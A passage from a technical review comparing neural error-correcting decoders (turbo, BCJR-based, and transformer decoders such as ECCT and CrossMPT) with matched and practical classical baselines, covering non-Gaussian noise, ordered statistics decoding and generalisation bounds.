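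The same limit applies when the marker code is combined with an outer code that has its own decoder. Streit and colleagues tested such combinations, and at low insertion and deletion rates, those with BCJRFormer had clearly lower error rates than those with BCJR. This is consistent with BCJR's optimality, which assumes that the outer code's symbols are independent. But the outer code constrains its symbols, and BCJRFormer was trained on sequences that satisfy those constraints.

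BCJR also needs the insertion, deletion and substitution rates as inputs. Streit and colleagues cite earlier recurrent decoders for marker codes that beat BCJR when it was given imperfect channel information, and was therefore no longer a matched reference.

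## Turbo decoders in non-Gaussian noise

Turbo codes, which 3G and 4G phones use, correct more errors than convolutional codes of the same rate, but exact decoding is infeasible at the usual block lengths, so the standard turbo decoder is only a near-optimal reference. It also assumes Gaussian noise. Kim and colleagues compared a neural turbo decoder with the standard one in noise that had more extreme values, and found the neural decoder much more robust. But their standard decoder still assumed Gaussian noise, and changing one formula would have matched it to the noise in these tests.

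### Two encoders and a shuffled message

A turbo encoder contains two copies of the same convolutional encoder. One encodes the message in its original order, and the other encodes it after an interleaver has shuffled the bits. The transmitter sends the message bits once, together with the check bits from both encoders, so the rate is 1/3.

The receiver has a BCJR decoder for each of the two encoders, and the decoders take turns. The first computes an LLR for every message bit from the received message bits and its encoder's check bits. The second does the same with the other encoder's check bits, using the first decoder's results as prior probabilities, and then passes its own results back to the first. After a fixed number of rounds, often six, the sign of each bit's final LLR determines its value.

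*TinyTurbo* (Hebbar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for these exchanges. A decoder subtracts the LLR of the received message bit and the prior LLR from its output LLR, and passes on the remainder. With an output LLR of 5, a received-bit LLR of 2 and a prior LLR of 1, it passes on 2. Without the subtraction, the other decoder would get back information it had sent earlier and count it as new evidence.

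Each BCJR decoder is exact for its own encoder and inputs, but the combination is not, because the two exchange only one number per bit. Suppose one decoder's inputs imply that two bits must be equal, with 00 and 11 equally likely. Each bit alone is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the decoder sends a zero for each, and the other decoder receives no information that the bits are equal. Further rounds can make up for some of this loss, but they also let evidence return to its source through several bits, and the subtraction removes only the evidence that returns most directly.

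Kim and colleagues point out that a network can therefore have a lower BER than the standard turbo decoder without contradicting any theorem. They trained networks to imitate each BCJR stage, joined them in a chain, and trained the whole chain in Gaussian noise at −1 dB. On 100-bit messages, the chain matched the standard decoder, and did better at 2 dB.

The networks had to imitate BCJR very accurately, because errors build up over the decoding rounds. The best network had a mean squared error of 0.0001 against BCJR's probabilities, but the turbo decoder built from it had a bit error rate of 0.006, compared with 0.002 for the standard decoder. With an error of 0.0024 per stage, the bit error rate was about 0.14.

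### Exact decoding of short turbo codes

The bit-wise rule requires a sum over all possible messages, and there are about 10^12 of them when a message has 40 bits. *Decomposing the Training of Deep Learned Turbo codes* (Mulgund, Devroye and colleagues, 2023) made this calculation feasible with the junction tree algorithm, a general method for exact inference on graphs.

The algorithm sums over one bit at a time. It multiplies all the terms that contain the bit and adds the results for 0 and 1, which leaves a table indexed by the other bits in those terms. In a convolutional code, each term contains only neighbouring bits, so the tables stay small and BCJR is fast. The interleaver of a turbo code puts distant bits into the same terms, which makes the tables larger. Time and memory grow exponentially with the number of bits in the largest table. The order in which the bits are summed strongly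 affects table size, but finding the best order is intractable, so Mulgund and colleagues used rules of thumb. They decoded codes with 40 message bits, and up to 80 when each encoder output depended on only three message bits.

They applied the method to TurboAE, a learned code whose encoders and decoders are neural networks. The original binary version, with its decoder fine-tuned for 40 bits, had a higher BER than a classical turbo code. Replacing the learned decoder with the exact one brought its BER below that of the classical code. The learned decoder therefore caused the poor first result, and the code itself was much better than that result suggested. The comparison does not show that TurboAE is a better code than the classical one, because the classical code was still decoded iteratively.

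Even an exact reference needs checking. Mulgund and colleagues used relative entropy, which cannot be negative, to measure how far the network's probabilities were from the exact ones. Their estimate was negative at a few points in training, and they suspect that numerical imprecision had made their reference decoder slightly suboptimal there.

In *Optimizing Serially Concatenated Neural Codes with Classical Decoders*, Clausius, Geiselhart and ten Brink (2022) built a turbo decoder from BCJR stages for longer learned codes. Each output of the convolutional encoder network could depend on 21 inputs, so a full trellis would need about a million states. They measured how much each input affected the output and dropped those with little effect, which left at most 128 states. On 64-bit messages, the learned decoder had a slightly lower block error rate than BCJR with six rounds. Increasing BCJR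 to 32 rounds improved it significantly at low SNR but hardly at all at high SNR, so part of the learned decoder's apparent advantage came from stopping BCJR after six rounds.

### The tests with heavy tails and bursts

Kim and colleagues first tested their network on noise from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. In this noise, 0.6 per cent of values are more than four standard deviations from zero, about a hundred times the share in Gaussian noise. The network performed significantly better than the standard turbo decoder, although it was trained only on Gaussian noise.

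In the second test, every symbol received Gaussian noise and, with a small probability, a much stronger Gaussian burst, as when radar pulses interfere with a 4G signal. The test compared the Gaussian-trained network, a copy of it fine-tuned on bursts, the standard turbo decoder, and the turbo decoder with each of two heuristics for bursts. One discards LLRs above a threshold, and the other reduces them to the threshold.

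The standard decoder failed completely, and the Gaussian-trained network did better. The fine-tuned network beat both heuristics at a burst strength of 3.5 but only approached the better one at strengths of 2 and 5. An exact decoder that uses the true noise distribution cannot have a higher BER than a heuristic, so at those two strengths the network was not optimal. *DeepTurbo* (2019), a network trained on both kinds of noise, improved significantly on the 2018 design, which is further evidence that the earlier network was not optimal.

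To explain why the classical decoder failed, Kim and colleagues added a single burst to the 50th symbol of a 100-symbol block and looked at the LLRs after one round. Both BCJR and the network made errors near the burst, but BCJR's LLRs were far larger. In later rounds, these overconfident values spread to other bits and changed correct decisions into wrong ones. However, the network had been trained on bursts, while BCJR used a formula for noise without them.

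The TinyTurbo decoder of Hebbar and colleagues is a better test of whether Gaussian training alone can prevent the overconfidence. It is a simplified turbo decoder with 18 learned weights that scale the three terms in the exchange rule, where every weight is ordinarily 1. After training in Gaussian noise, 17 of the 18 weights were below 1. Without retraining, the decoder was significantly more robust to bursts than the classical turbo decoders, and a single large burst rarely changed the sign of its LLRs. Hebbar and colleagues conjecture that the weights counteract exaggerated LLRs. If so, a classical decoder could gain some of the same robustness from a few scaling factors alone.

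### The matched decoder for independent bursts

In Kim and colleagues' model, bursts strike each symbol independently, so a decoder can average over burst and no burst one symbol at a time. They argue that the turbo decoder cannot easily be adapted to bursts because the burst positions are hidden and have to be decoded together with the message, but that argument applies to bursts that last for several symbols.

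Suppose the background noise has variance 0.5, and with probability 0.05 a burst adds noise of variance 12. (This is close to their strength of 3.5 if that figure is a standard deviation. Their text gives it once as a standard deviation and once as a variance.) The total variance during a burst is 12.5. The likelihood of a received value r, if the transmitter sent x, is then a mixture of two Gaussians:

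p(r | x) = 0.95 · N(r; x, 0.5) + 0.05 · N(r; x, 12.5).

Suppose the receiver reads r = 5. The Gaussian formula gives an LLR of 2 × 5/0.5 = 20, or odds of about 500 million to one that the symbol was +1. Without a burst, the noise would have to be 4 if the transmitter sent +1, or 6 if it sent −1. Both are extremely unlikely at a variance of 0.5, so the reading almost certainly comes from a burst. The mixture likelihood is 0.0030 for +1 and 0.0013 for −1, which gives an LLR of about 0.8, or odds of 2.2 to one.

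| Received value | Gaussian LLR, variance 0.5 | Gaussian LLR, variance 1.1 | Matched LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The third column is for a Gaussian decoder that uses the correct total variance, 0.5 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.1. It still gives too much weight to large readings, and it now gives too little to the small, reliable ones. The matched LLR rises to a peak of about 4.4 and then falls to less than 1. The heuristic that reduces large LLRs to a threshold imitates the peak, and the one that discards them imitates the tail.

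If the transmitter sends +1 and a burst turns it into −5, the frozen decoder receives an LLR of −20 and needs five clean readings of +1, each with an LLR of 4, to cancel it. The matched decoder receives −0.8, which one clean reading outweighs. About half of all 300-symbol blocks contain a reading at least this misleading.

Matching the decoder to t-distributed noise is just as easy. With 3 degrees of freedom and variance 1, the LLR is 2 ln[(1 + (r + 1)²)/(1 + (r − 1)²)]. Its magnitude is at most about 3.5. For r = 5, it is about 1.6, while the Gaussian formula gives 10.

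In both cases only the LLRs entering the decoder change, while the BCJR stages and the interleaver stay the same. The published comparison therefore shows that the networks were more robust than a turbo decoder with the wrong noise model, and in one setting better than two heuristic repairs. It does not test whether a network can match or beat a turbo decoder with the right noise model. For 40-bit codes, the networks could even be compared with an exact optimum, because the junction tree method works for any channel that treats symbols independently. Mulgund and colleagues used this method only in Gaussian noise.

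*Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) includes a matched reference for a short block code in similar noise. It reports that a neural decoder outperformed maximum-likelihood (ML) decoding with the known noise distribution. If the gain is in frame error rate, which ML decoding minimises for equally likely codewords, it must be due to sampling error or a mismatch in the reference. If the gain is in bit error rate, the right reference is bit-wise decoding.

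When bursts do last for several symbols, the decoder can include the presence of a burst in the state of a BCJR trellis. Chen, Karanov and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Receiver Design for Differentially Encoded PSK in Bursty Impulsive Noise Channels*, used this approach for a noise model in which the noise level tends to persist from one symbol to the next. Their best receiver came within about 1 dB of the theoretical limit. It did so without a neural network, but they assumed that it had the exact noise parameters.

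### What a Gaussian decoder guarantees in other noise

A nearest-neighbour decoder chooses the codeword closest to the received signal, which makes it the maximum-likelihood decoder for Gaussian noise. *The Dispersion of Nearest-Neighbor Decoding for Additive Non-Gaussian Channels* (2015) states a 1996 result by Amos Lapidoth for noise that is not Gaussian. Long random codes with Gaussian symbols and a nearest-neighbour decoder can still reach the Gaussian capacity for the same noise variance, but no higher rate. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020) adds that the matched capacity is strictly higher whenever the noise is not Gaussian.

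In the burst example the total variance is 1.1. With a signal power of 1, the Gaussian capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1/1.1), or 0.47 bits per symbol, which is the highest rate a nearest-neighbour decoder can reach. A receiver given the locations of the bursts could reach 0.76 bits. The true capacity lies between these two figures, and the difference between it and 0.47 is the rate lost by keeping the decoder frozen.

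Kim and colleagues cite Lapidoth's result as a guarantee about bit error rates at any block length, and conclude that Viterbi decoding is naturally robust while turbo decoding is not. But the result concerns the rates that long random codes can reach, and guarantees no bit error rate for a particular code of finite length. Even without coding, two kinds of noise with the same variance can produce different error rates. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, a receiver that looks only at the sign of each symbol is wrong 0.08 per cent of the time. If bursts of noise with variance 10 instead affect 1 per cent of the symbols and the others get no noise, the overall variance is the same, but the error rate is 0.38 per cent. At ten times the noise power, Gaussian noise causes more errors than bursts, 16 per cent compared with 0.5 per cent.

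A robustness test should state whether noise bursts add to the total noise power. In the model of Kim and colleagues, they are added to the background noise. *Deepcode* (2018), which presents a neural code for channels with feedback, instead reduced the background noise as bursts became more frequent, keeping the total power constant at −1 dB. The code's bit error rate (BER) fell as bursts became more frequent, but this is weak evidence that the decoder handles bursts well, because most symbols were also becoming less noisy.

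### When nobody knows the noise distribution

A matched decoder needs a noise model, and real receivers often lack one. Chen and colleagues list measured interference from electric vehicles, power lines and substations, and note that errors in the estimated noise parameters can significantly affect a matched detector's reliability. Learning the right likelihood from data may be the practical approach, even if a network would never beat a decoder that already has it.

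Fine-tuning a neural decoder for a new channel requires a lot of data. Jiang and colleagues report that it takes 10,000 training steps and a million blocks of known data. They used meta-learning to train their MIND decoder on several channels, looking for starting weights that need only a few more steps to adapt. It then adapts in one step with 100 blocks, or in ten steps with 1,000. On channels from its training set, a single step brought its performance close to that of fully fine-tuned networks. On bursts with a standard deviation of 100, compared with at most 5 in training, ten steps improved it further. An ordinary network trained on the same mixture of channels became unstable when given the same single step.

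Jiang and colleagues justify the missing classical baseline by saying that most non-Gaussian channels have no closed-form optimal decoder. But the noise in their main tests is independent from symbol to symbol, so BCJR with the right likelihood is exactly optimal for the convolutional code. Their most extreme channel may be one of the easiest for a classical decoder. Its bursts have a standard deviation of 100, so about 98 per cent of them give readings beyond ±3, and a decoder that ignored such readings would lose very little.

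A fairer classical competitor would estimate the noise from the same data. At rate 1/2, the 100 blocks contain 20,000 symbols, and because the transmitted symbols are known, the receiver can calculate the noise on each one. If 5 per cent are strong bursts, there are about 1,000 of them, enough to estimate the burst probability to within about 3 per cent and the burst variance to within about 5 per cent (one standard error). Any advantage for MIND would then have to come from noise that fits no simple formula, which these tests did not include.

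Yang and colleagues make a smaller part of the receiver learnable. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units learns the likelihood of a received value for each arrow of the trellis, and the Viterbi or BCJR algorithm does the remaining computation. A few hundred known symbols are enough to train the network. In Gaussian noise, the receiver came very close to one with exact knowledge of the channel. For a Bluetooth signal with interference between neighbouring symbols, training on 256 known samples brought it within about 0.5 dB of such a reference. This gap directly measures the performance lost by learning, because the reference's channel model matched the actual channel here.

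Yang and colleagues also tested Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and interference from another transmitter as strong as the signal. The learned receiver beat the Gaussian one in both cases, and the Gaussian one failed altogether under interference. But they give the formula for the Cauchy distribution, and putting it into the Viterbi algorithm would have given them a matched reference for Cauchy noise too.

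Learning the likelihood also helps in iterative decoding. An earlier method, BCJRNet, learns the probability of each trellis arrow given the received value, and that probability depends on how common the arrows were in training. In a turbo loop, the prior probabilities change with every round. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, BCJRNet failed in this setting, while the learned likelihood worked.

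*The Trainable BCJR and Its Applications* (Magnaldi and Montorsi, 2026) makes even more of the receiver trainable by rewriting BCJR as a recurrent network that can learn from known symbols without a description of the channel. On a channel where each symbol interferes with the next, the network's BER matched that of a BCJR decoder with full channel knowledge from 0 to 9 dB. The noise was Gaussian throughout, so only the interference was unknown.

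Besides learning the noise, training with a hand-designed error measure can also protect a decoder against bursts. *Low-Latency Joint Source-Channel Coding with Multiple Constant Curvature Curves* (2026) compares a standard neural network with a decoder trained on a Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme values. The task was to transmit continuous values, and bursts with ten times the usual standard deviation hit 10 per cent of the samples. The Huber-trained decoder's loss of quality was smaller than the network's by 1.64 percentage points with four transmitted symbols per value and by 0.06 points with six.

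## Transformer decoders for block codes and the choice of baseline

For many block codes the exact optimum takes too much computation to find, so researchers compare a learned decoder with a practical algorithm. The choice of algorithm can reverse the conclusion. *Error Correction Code Transformer* (Choukroun and Wolf) and *CrossMPT* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) each presented a transformer decoder with far lower bit error rates than belief propagation on many codes. *On the Design and Performance of Machine Learning Based Error Correcting Decoders* (Yuan, Scheepers and colleagues, 2024) then compared both transformers with a simple form of ordered statistics decoding on three codes and found that both performed worse on all three.

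### Parity checks and the syndrome

A block code is linear if adding any two codewords bit by bit, without carrying, gives another codeword. Parity checks define such a code, and each check requires a particular set of bits to contain an even number of ones. The (7,4) Hamming code has three checks: one on bits 1, 2, 3 and 5, one on bits 2, 3, 4 and 6, and one on bits 1, 3, 4 and 7. An (n, k) code needs n − k checks, which form the rows of its parity-check matrix.

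In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the transmitter sends 0100110 and the receiver gets −0.75, 0.98, −0.31, 0.18, 3.08, 1.08 and −1.23. Reading positive values as 1 and negative values as 0 gives 0101110, in which the fourth bit is wrong. The first check holds, but the second and third fail. This pattern, 011, is the syndrome, and it depends only on which bits the noise flipped because every codeword satisfies all the checks.

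Many error patterns produce the same syndrome. An error in bit 4 gives 011, as do errors in both bits 1 and 2, errors in both bits 6 and 7, and thirteen other patterns. Maximum-likelihood (ML) decoding chooses the pattern whose flipped readings have the smallest total magnitude. The total is 0.18 for bit 4, 1.73 for bits 1 and 2, and 2.31 for bits 6 and 7, so the decoder flips bit 4. A code with k message bits has 2^k patterns to compare for each syndrome, one for each codeword, which is about 2 × 10^15 patterns when k is 51.

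Le Bidan, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Code Automorphisms for Improved Syndrome-Based Neural Decoding* that the magnitudes and the syndrome together contain everything ML decoding needs. Both transformers take them as input.

### Belief propagation

Belief propagation avoids the search by passing messages along a graph that links each bit to the checks containing it. Adiga, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Belief Propagation Decoders*, give the rules. Each bit first sends its log-likelihood ratio (LLR) to its checks. Each check then replies to each of its bits with the LLR that the other bits in the check imply. If those bits sent the values L, the size of the reply is

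2 arctanh ∏ tanh(|L|/2),

and its sign favours the value that makes the number of ones even. Each bit adds the replies to its own LLR. In the next round it sends each check this total minus that check's last reply, much as a turbo decoder does. The process stops when all the checks hold or after a fixed number of rounds.

With a noise variance of 1, the LLRs in the example are twice the readings, so bit 4 starts at 0.36 in favour of a one. The other bits in the second check read 1, 0 and 1, so bit 4 must be 0 for the check to hold. Their LLRs have magnitudes of 1.96, 0.62 and 2.16, which gives a reply of 0.36 in favour of a zero. The third check's reply is 0.32, also in favour of a zero. After this one round, the total for bit 4 is about 0.3 in favour of a zero, and all three checks hold.

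This version is the sum-product algorithm. The min-sum version needs less computation because it replaces the formula with the smallest magnitude among the other bits. In the example, that magnitude is 0.62 for both checks, so min-sum overstates the confidence.

Even sum-product is inexact here because bits 3 and 4 both belong to the second and third checks, which creates a cycle in the graph. The two checks' messages to bit 4 rely on the same reading of bit 3, but the decoder adds them as if they were independent. Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes suit belief propagation because their matrices contain few ones, so designers can keep short cycles rare. BCH codes are constructed algebraically and have much denser matrices. In the matrices that Park and colleagues used, ones make up 32 per cent of the entries for a (63,45) BCH code and 9 per cent for a (121,70) LDPC code. A decoder that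 beats belief propagation on a BCH code has therefore beaten an algorithm designed for a different kind of code.

### Ordered statistics decoding

Ordered statistics decoding works on any linear code and does not use the graph. In the example, the four most reliable readings are at positions 5, 7, 6 and 2, and they round to 1, 0, 1 and 1. The parity checks determine the other three bits from these four, so the unreliable reading at position 4 is not used. The result is 0100110, the codeword that the transmitter sent.

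This is order 0, which flips none of the k chosen bits and fails whenever one of them is wrong. Order 1 also tries flipping each of them in turn, so it corrects any single error among them unless another candidate fits the received signal better. Higher orders flip more bits at once. Most of the computation at order 1 is Gaussian elimination, which finds how the chosen bits determine the others. The decoder has to repeat it for every block because the ranking of the readings changes.

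### How ECCT and CrossMPT decode

The Error Correction Code Transformer (ECCT) of Choukroun and Wolf takes the n magnitudes and the n − k syndrome bits as input, 2n − k numbers in total. It multiplies each number by a learned vector of up to 128 entries, so an unreliable reading starts with a vector close to zero. Attention layers, six in the main comparisons, then update these vectors by combining information from different positions. A mask derived from the parity-check matrix lets two bits interact only if they share a check, and a bit and a syndrome entry only if the bit is part of that check.

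The output has one number per transmitted bit, and the decoder should flip each bit whose number is negative. For the example above, Yuan and colleagues give the illustrative output 5.2, 5.7, 2.4, −6.1, 6.1, 5.5 and 6.8, so the decoder flips only bit 4.

Neither the magnitudes nor the syndrome reveals which codeword the transmitter sent, so the network can train on noisy copies of the all-zeros codeword alone, and its error rate is provably the same for every other codeword. This avoids the problem Gruber and colleagues had with unseen codewords. But the network must still learn which error pattern to choose for each syndrome, and the number of possible syndromes doubles with each added check. Le Bidan and colleagues conclude that the approach is best suited to short codes with few checks.

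CrossMPT uses separate sets of vectors for the magnitudes and the syndrome. Each layer updates the magnitude vectors using the syndrome vectors, then updates the syndrome vectors using the new magnitude vectors. Its masks are the parity-check matrix and its transpose, so information passes back and forth between bits and checks, as in belief propagation. The two updates share their weights, so CrossMPT has the same number of parameters as ECCT.

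The table shows bit error rates at an Eb/N0 of 6 dB, converted from the logarithms that Park and colleagues report. Belief propagation ran for 50 rounds. The last column is for successive cancellation list decoding, a standard algorithm for polar codes. It decodes one bit at a time and here kept the four most promising partial messages.

| Code | Belief propagation | ECCT | CrossMPT | List decoding |
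|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCH (31,16) | 5.0 × 10^-4 | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 3.8 × 10^-6 | – |
| BCH (63,51) | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | – |
| Polar (128,64) | 2.1 × 10^-3 | 5.1 × 10^-6 | 3.9 × 10^-7 | 2.7 × 10^-8 |

On the polar code, CrossMPT made about 5,000 times fewer bit errors than belief propagation and about 14 times more than list decoding. The CrossMPT paper gives the first comparison in its main results table and the second in an appendix.

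### The same transformers against ordered statistics decoding

Yuan and colleagues reproduced both transformers for the BCH codes (31,16), (63,51) and (127,64). They used 128-entry vectors and six layers, and also tried ten layers for the longest code. For the two shorter codes, ECCT has about 1.2 million trained parameters and CrossMPT has almost the same number. The classical decoders were ordered statistics decoding of orders 0 and 1, and a hard-decision decoder, which rounds every reading to a bit and corrects up to a fixed number of errors.

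On the (31,16) code, both transformers came close to ML decoding and beat order 0, but order 1, with 16 test patterns, did better. The results were very similar on the (63,51) code, where order 1 used 51 test patterns. On the (127,64) code, both transformers did much worse than even the hard-decision decoder, which ignores the magnitudes. Using ten layers hardly helped. Order 1, with 64 test patterns, was about 2 dB better than the transformers.

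The transformers were further from the optimum than the 2 dB gap suggests, because the decoder that beat them was itself well short of optimal. *Semantic Error Correction and Decoding for Short Block Codes* (2026) gives a rule that ordered statistics decoding approaches ML performance at order d/4 − 1, rounded up, where d is the smallest number of places in which two codewords differ. The two shorter codes have a d of 7 and 5, so they need order 1. The (127,64) code has a d of 21, so it needs order 5, which means about 8.3 million candidates.

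If anything, the error measure also favoured the transformers. Yuan and colleagues compared bit error rates, and the transformers are trained on individual bits, whereas ordered statistics decoding looks for the best whole codeword. Le Bidan and colleagues note that decoders trained on individual bits typically have very good bit error rates but lag further behind in frame error rate.

Distribution shift cannot explain the gap either. For their main comparisons, Choukroun and Wolf trained ECCT with Gaussian noise at 3 to 7 dB and tested it with Gaussian noise at 4, 5 and 6 dB. A more likely cause is the number of parity checks. The two shorter codes have 15 and 12, while the longest has 63, so the decoder has far more syndromes to learn for the longest code.

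### A network that decodes optimally without training

Earlier researchers had trained small, fully connected networks that came close to optimal error rates on very short codes. Yuan and colleagues proved that a network of this kind can decode optimally without any training. In Gaussian noise, the ML codeword is the one whose symbols s have the smallest squared distance from the received signal r:

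Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ)² = Σrᵢ² − 2Σrᵢsᵢ + n.

The first and last terms are the same for every codeword, so the decoder only has to maximise Σrᵢsᵢ, which is the block-wise rule. Each symbol is 2cᵢ − 1, where cᵢ is the corresponding bit, so this sum equals 2Σrᵢcᵢ − Σrᵢ. Since Σrᵢ is also the same for every codeword, the ML codeword is the one with the largest Σrᵢcᵢ, the sum of the received numbers at the positions of its ones. In the example, 0100110 scores 0.98 + 3.08 + 1.08 = 5.14, and the runner-up, 1001110, scores 3.59.

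A single layer of a neural network computes sums of this form. Gültekin and colleagues state a version of the theorem for a network with n inputs, 2^k outputs and a matrix of binary weights whose columns are the codewords. For any linear block code, choosing the largest output minimises the frame error rate. In a second theorem, an added layer carries out the bit-wise rule, and the resulting network minimises the bit error rate. Both proofs assume Gaussian noise and equally likely codewords. If the noise changed to bursts, these weights would be a frozen reference, proven optimal only for the original Gaussian noise.

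The sixteen codewords of the (7,4) Hamming code contain 56 ones, so the untrained network has 56 connections. The trained network it replaces has a hidden layer of seven units and 7 × 7 + 7 × 16 = 161 connections. For the (16,8) polar code, the network that Gruber and colleagues trained to the optimal bit error rate has 12,544 connections with real-valued weights. The untrained network reaches the same error rate with 3,072 connections with binary weights.

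Gültekin and colleagues say that their constructions are not really neural networks, only another way of carrying out the ML rule. This weakens any claim that a small network has "learned" optimal decoding. If a network can store the whole codebook, an optimal error rate shows only that training found weights that work as well as a list of codewords. It is not evidence that the network found a rule for generating the code, or an algorithm faster than comparing every codeword. The theorem also does not show that trained networks work by listing codewords. For networks that read the signal directly, testing on codewords left out of training, as Gruber and colleagues did, can distinguish a stored list from a learned rule.

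For the (31,16) code, where the transformers came closest to the optimum, the same count gives 31 × 2^15 ones in the codewords. A network that performs exact ML decoding therefore has about 1.02 million binary connections, fewer than the 1.2 million trained parameters of ECCT. Near-optimal decoding is more impressive for larger codes, because the network cannot store every codeword. A (63,45) code has 3.5 × 10^13 codewords, far too many for a network with a million parameters. But at this size, decoding from a full list of codewords is also impractical. Even for a (31,21) BCH code, the optimal network has 32.5 million connections, though a trained network with 2.08 million decoded that code worse than a hard-decision decoder.

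### Longer training

Better training might change Yuan and colleagues' ranking. Le Bidan and colleagues argue that many published results for these decoders underestimate the networks because researchers stopped training too early. They trained an ECCT with 1.2 million parameters for the (63,45) BCH code. After as many training steps as in the original setup, its bit error rate was about the same as the published one. Training four times longer reduced the rate at 6 dB by a factor of 100. They generated the training signals for this code at 2 dB, which is 4 dB below the SNR at which they measured this improvement.

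They also made better use of each training signal. In these BCH codes, cyclic shifts and certain other rearrangements turn one codeword into another. Rearranging a received signal in the same way gives a new training example whose correct answer is already known. For the (31,21) code, each signal has 155 such versions. With a million signals and no rearrangement, the network began to overfit after about a hundred passes through the data. With rearrangement, it kept improving for at least a thousand passes and ended much closer to ML decoding.

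In most of these experiments, ordered statistics decoding of a high enough order to be practically optimal provided both the training targets and the reference, as BCJR did for the recurrent decoders. The best models came close to ML performance on the codes tested, which were a (31,21) and a (63,45) BCH code and a (128,64) polar code. Le Bidan and colleagues did not test the three codes of Yuan and colleagues, so it is unknown how much of the 2 dB gap on the (127,64) code longer training would close.

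*Lowering the Error Floor of Error Correction Code Transformer* (2025) reports that ECCT's error rate falls much more slowly at high SNR, even on BCH codes. Combining the transformer with a classical hard-decision decoder improved performance significantly, so the classical decoder could correct errors that the transformer missed.

### Longer codes, many codes and speed

Even belief propagation can be hard to beat on longer codes. Park and colleagues report that CrossMPT had a lower bit error rate than 100 rounds of belief propagation on a (648,540) LDPC code. But *Interplay Between Belief Propagation and Transformer* (Lau, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that all the transformers it tested, including CrossMPT, clearly trailed 20 rounds of belief propagation on LDPC codes of length 408 and 816. The paper's own transformer gained about 0.2 dB over belief propagation at length 128. The number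 of checks may explain the conflict, since the (648,540) code has 108 and the (816,408) code has 408. The two groups also used different error measures, and Park and colleagues used a deeper network.

A single transformer can decode several codes. Park, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention Message-Passing Transformers for Code-Agnostic Decoding in 6G Networks*, trained one model on two BCH codes and two LDPC codes. It did slightly worse than separate CrossMPT models and about as well as separate ECCT models. The model in Choukroun and Wolf's *A Foundation Model for Error Correction Codes* (2024) can also decode codes it was not trained on. This is an advantage over decoders that need retraining for each code, but ordered statistics decoding already works on any linear code without training.

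Park and colleagues (2025) also combine two CrossMPT branches that use different parity-check matrices for the same code. On the (127,64) BCH code, this reduced the bit error rate more than tenfold. Their plot compares the combined decoder only with belief propagation and a single CrossMPT, so it does not show whether the combination would beat ordered statistics decoding. Belief propagation is still a common baseline. *Score Based Error Correcting Code Decoder* (2026) plots it as the only classical decoder for three codes, including the (63,45) BCH code.

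The best argument for transformers may be their speed on parallel hardware, but the evidence so far is limited. A transformer performs the same matrix multiplications for every block, which suits graphics processors, while Gaussian elimination is harder to run in parallel. On a graphics card, CrossMPT decoded a block of the (63,45) code in 326 microseconds. Yuan and colleagues left a precise comparison of complexity to future work, and Choukroun and Wolf concede that their decoder may need more memory, power and computation than classical ones. The published operation counts are also inconsistent. Park and colleagues give 11.8 million operations per block for the (63,45) code in one paper and 99.8 million in the other, but the same running time in both.

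Another approach keeps the classical search and learns only the order in which it tries candidates. *Policy-Guided MCTS for near Maximum-Likelihood Decoding of Short Codes* (2025) does this without Gaussian elimination and uses ordered statistics decoding as its benchmark. Without the elimination, the search has to cover more error patterns. To approach maximum-likelihood performance on a (32,16) code, it has to go up to order 5, or up to 6,885 candidates, while the standard algorithm goes up to order 3, or 697 candidates. The method therefore depends on the learned policy finding the right candidate early.

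Ordered statistics decoding is a good reference only if all messages are equally likely, because it approximates maximum likelihood decoding. The optimum for text is maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which takes into account that some messages are more probable than others. *Semantic Ordered Statistics Decoding* (2026) adds a language model that estimates which text is probable, and gains 1.5 dB over the ordinary algorithm on a (127,64) BCH code carrying text. Training ECCT and CrossMPT on text could not produce this gain, because their inputs carry no information about which codeword the transmitter sent.

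### What the generalisation bounds guarantee

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders*, prove a limit on how much worse ECCT can do on new signals than on its training signals. The generalisation gap is the true bit error rate minus the average rate on the training set. For a decoder with one attention layer and m training signals, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

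4/√m + √(ln(1/δ)/2m) + 12√((L + (2u + 2)d²) ln(18√(md)BL²)/m).

Here L is the number of inputs, d is the length of the learned vectors (not the code distance), u sets the width of the network's hidden layers, and B combines limits on the sizes of the weights and inputs. The bound falls as 1/√m and grows roughly as the square root of the code length. It is tighter with masking and looser with more layers. In simulations with 12,800 training signals, the measured gap also grew with the number of layers and the length of the input. Adiga and colleagues had earlier proved a similar bound for belief propagation with learned weights, and that bound grows linearly with the number of decoding rounds.

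These results describe how the gap scales but give no useful numerical guarantee at practical sizes. The original ECCT was trained on 128 million signals with d = 128 and u = 4. For the (63,45) code, L is 81, and with B set to 1 the last term alone is about 2.1, which is more than the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing that term to 0.001 would take at least four million times as many training signals.

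Even a tight bound on the generalisation gap would not measure how far a decoder is from optimal. A decoder that gets 10 per cent of bits wrong in both training and use has a generalisation gap of zero, even if maximum-likelihood decoding would make far fewer errors. The bound could detect the overfitting that Le Bidan and colleagues saw with a fixed training set, but not the undertraining that, in their view, affected many published results. The proof also assumes that training and test signals come from the same distribution, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold if the noise distribution changes or someone deliberately alters the received signal.

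## Small perturbations of the received signal

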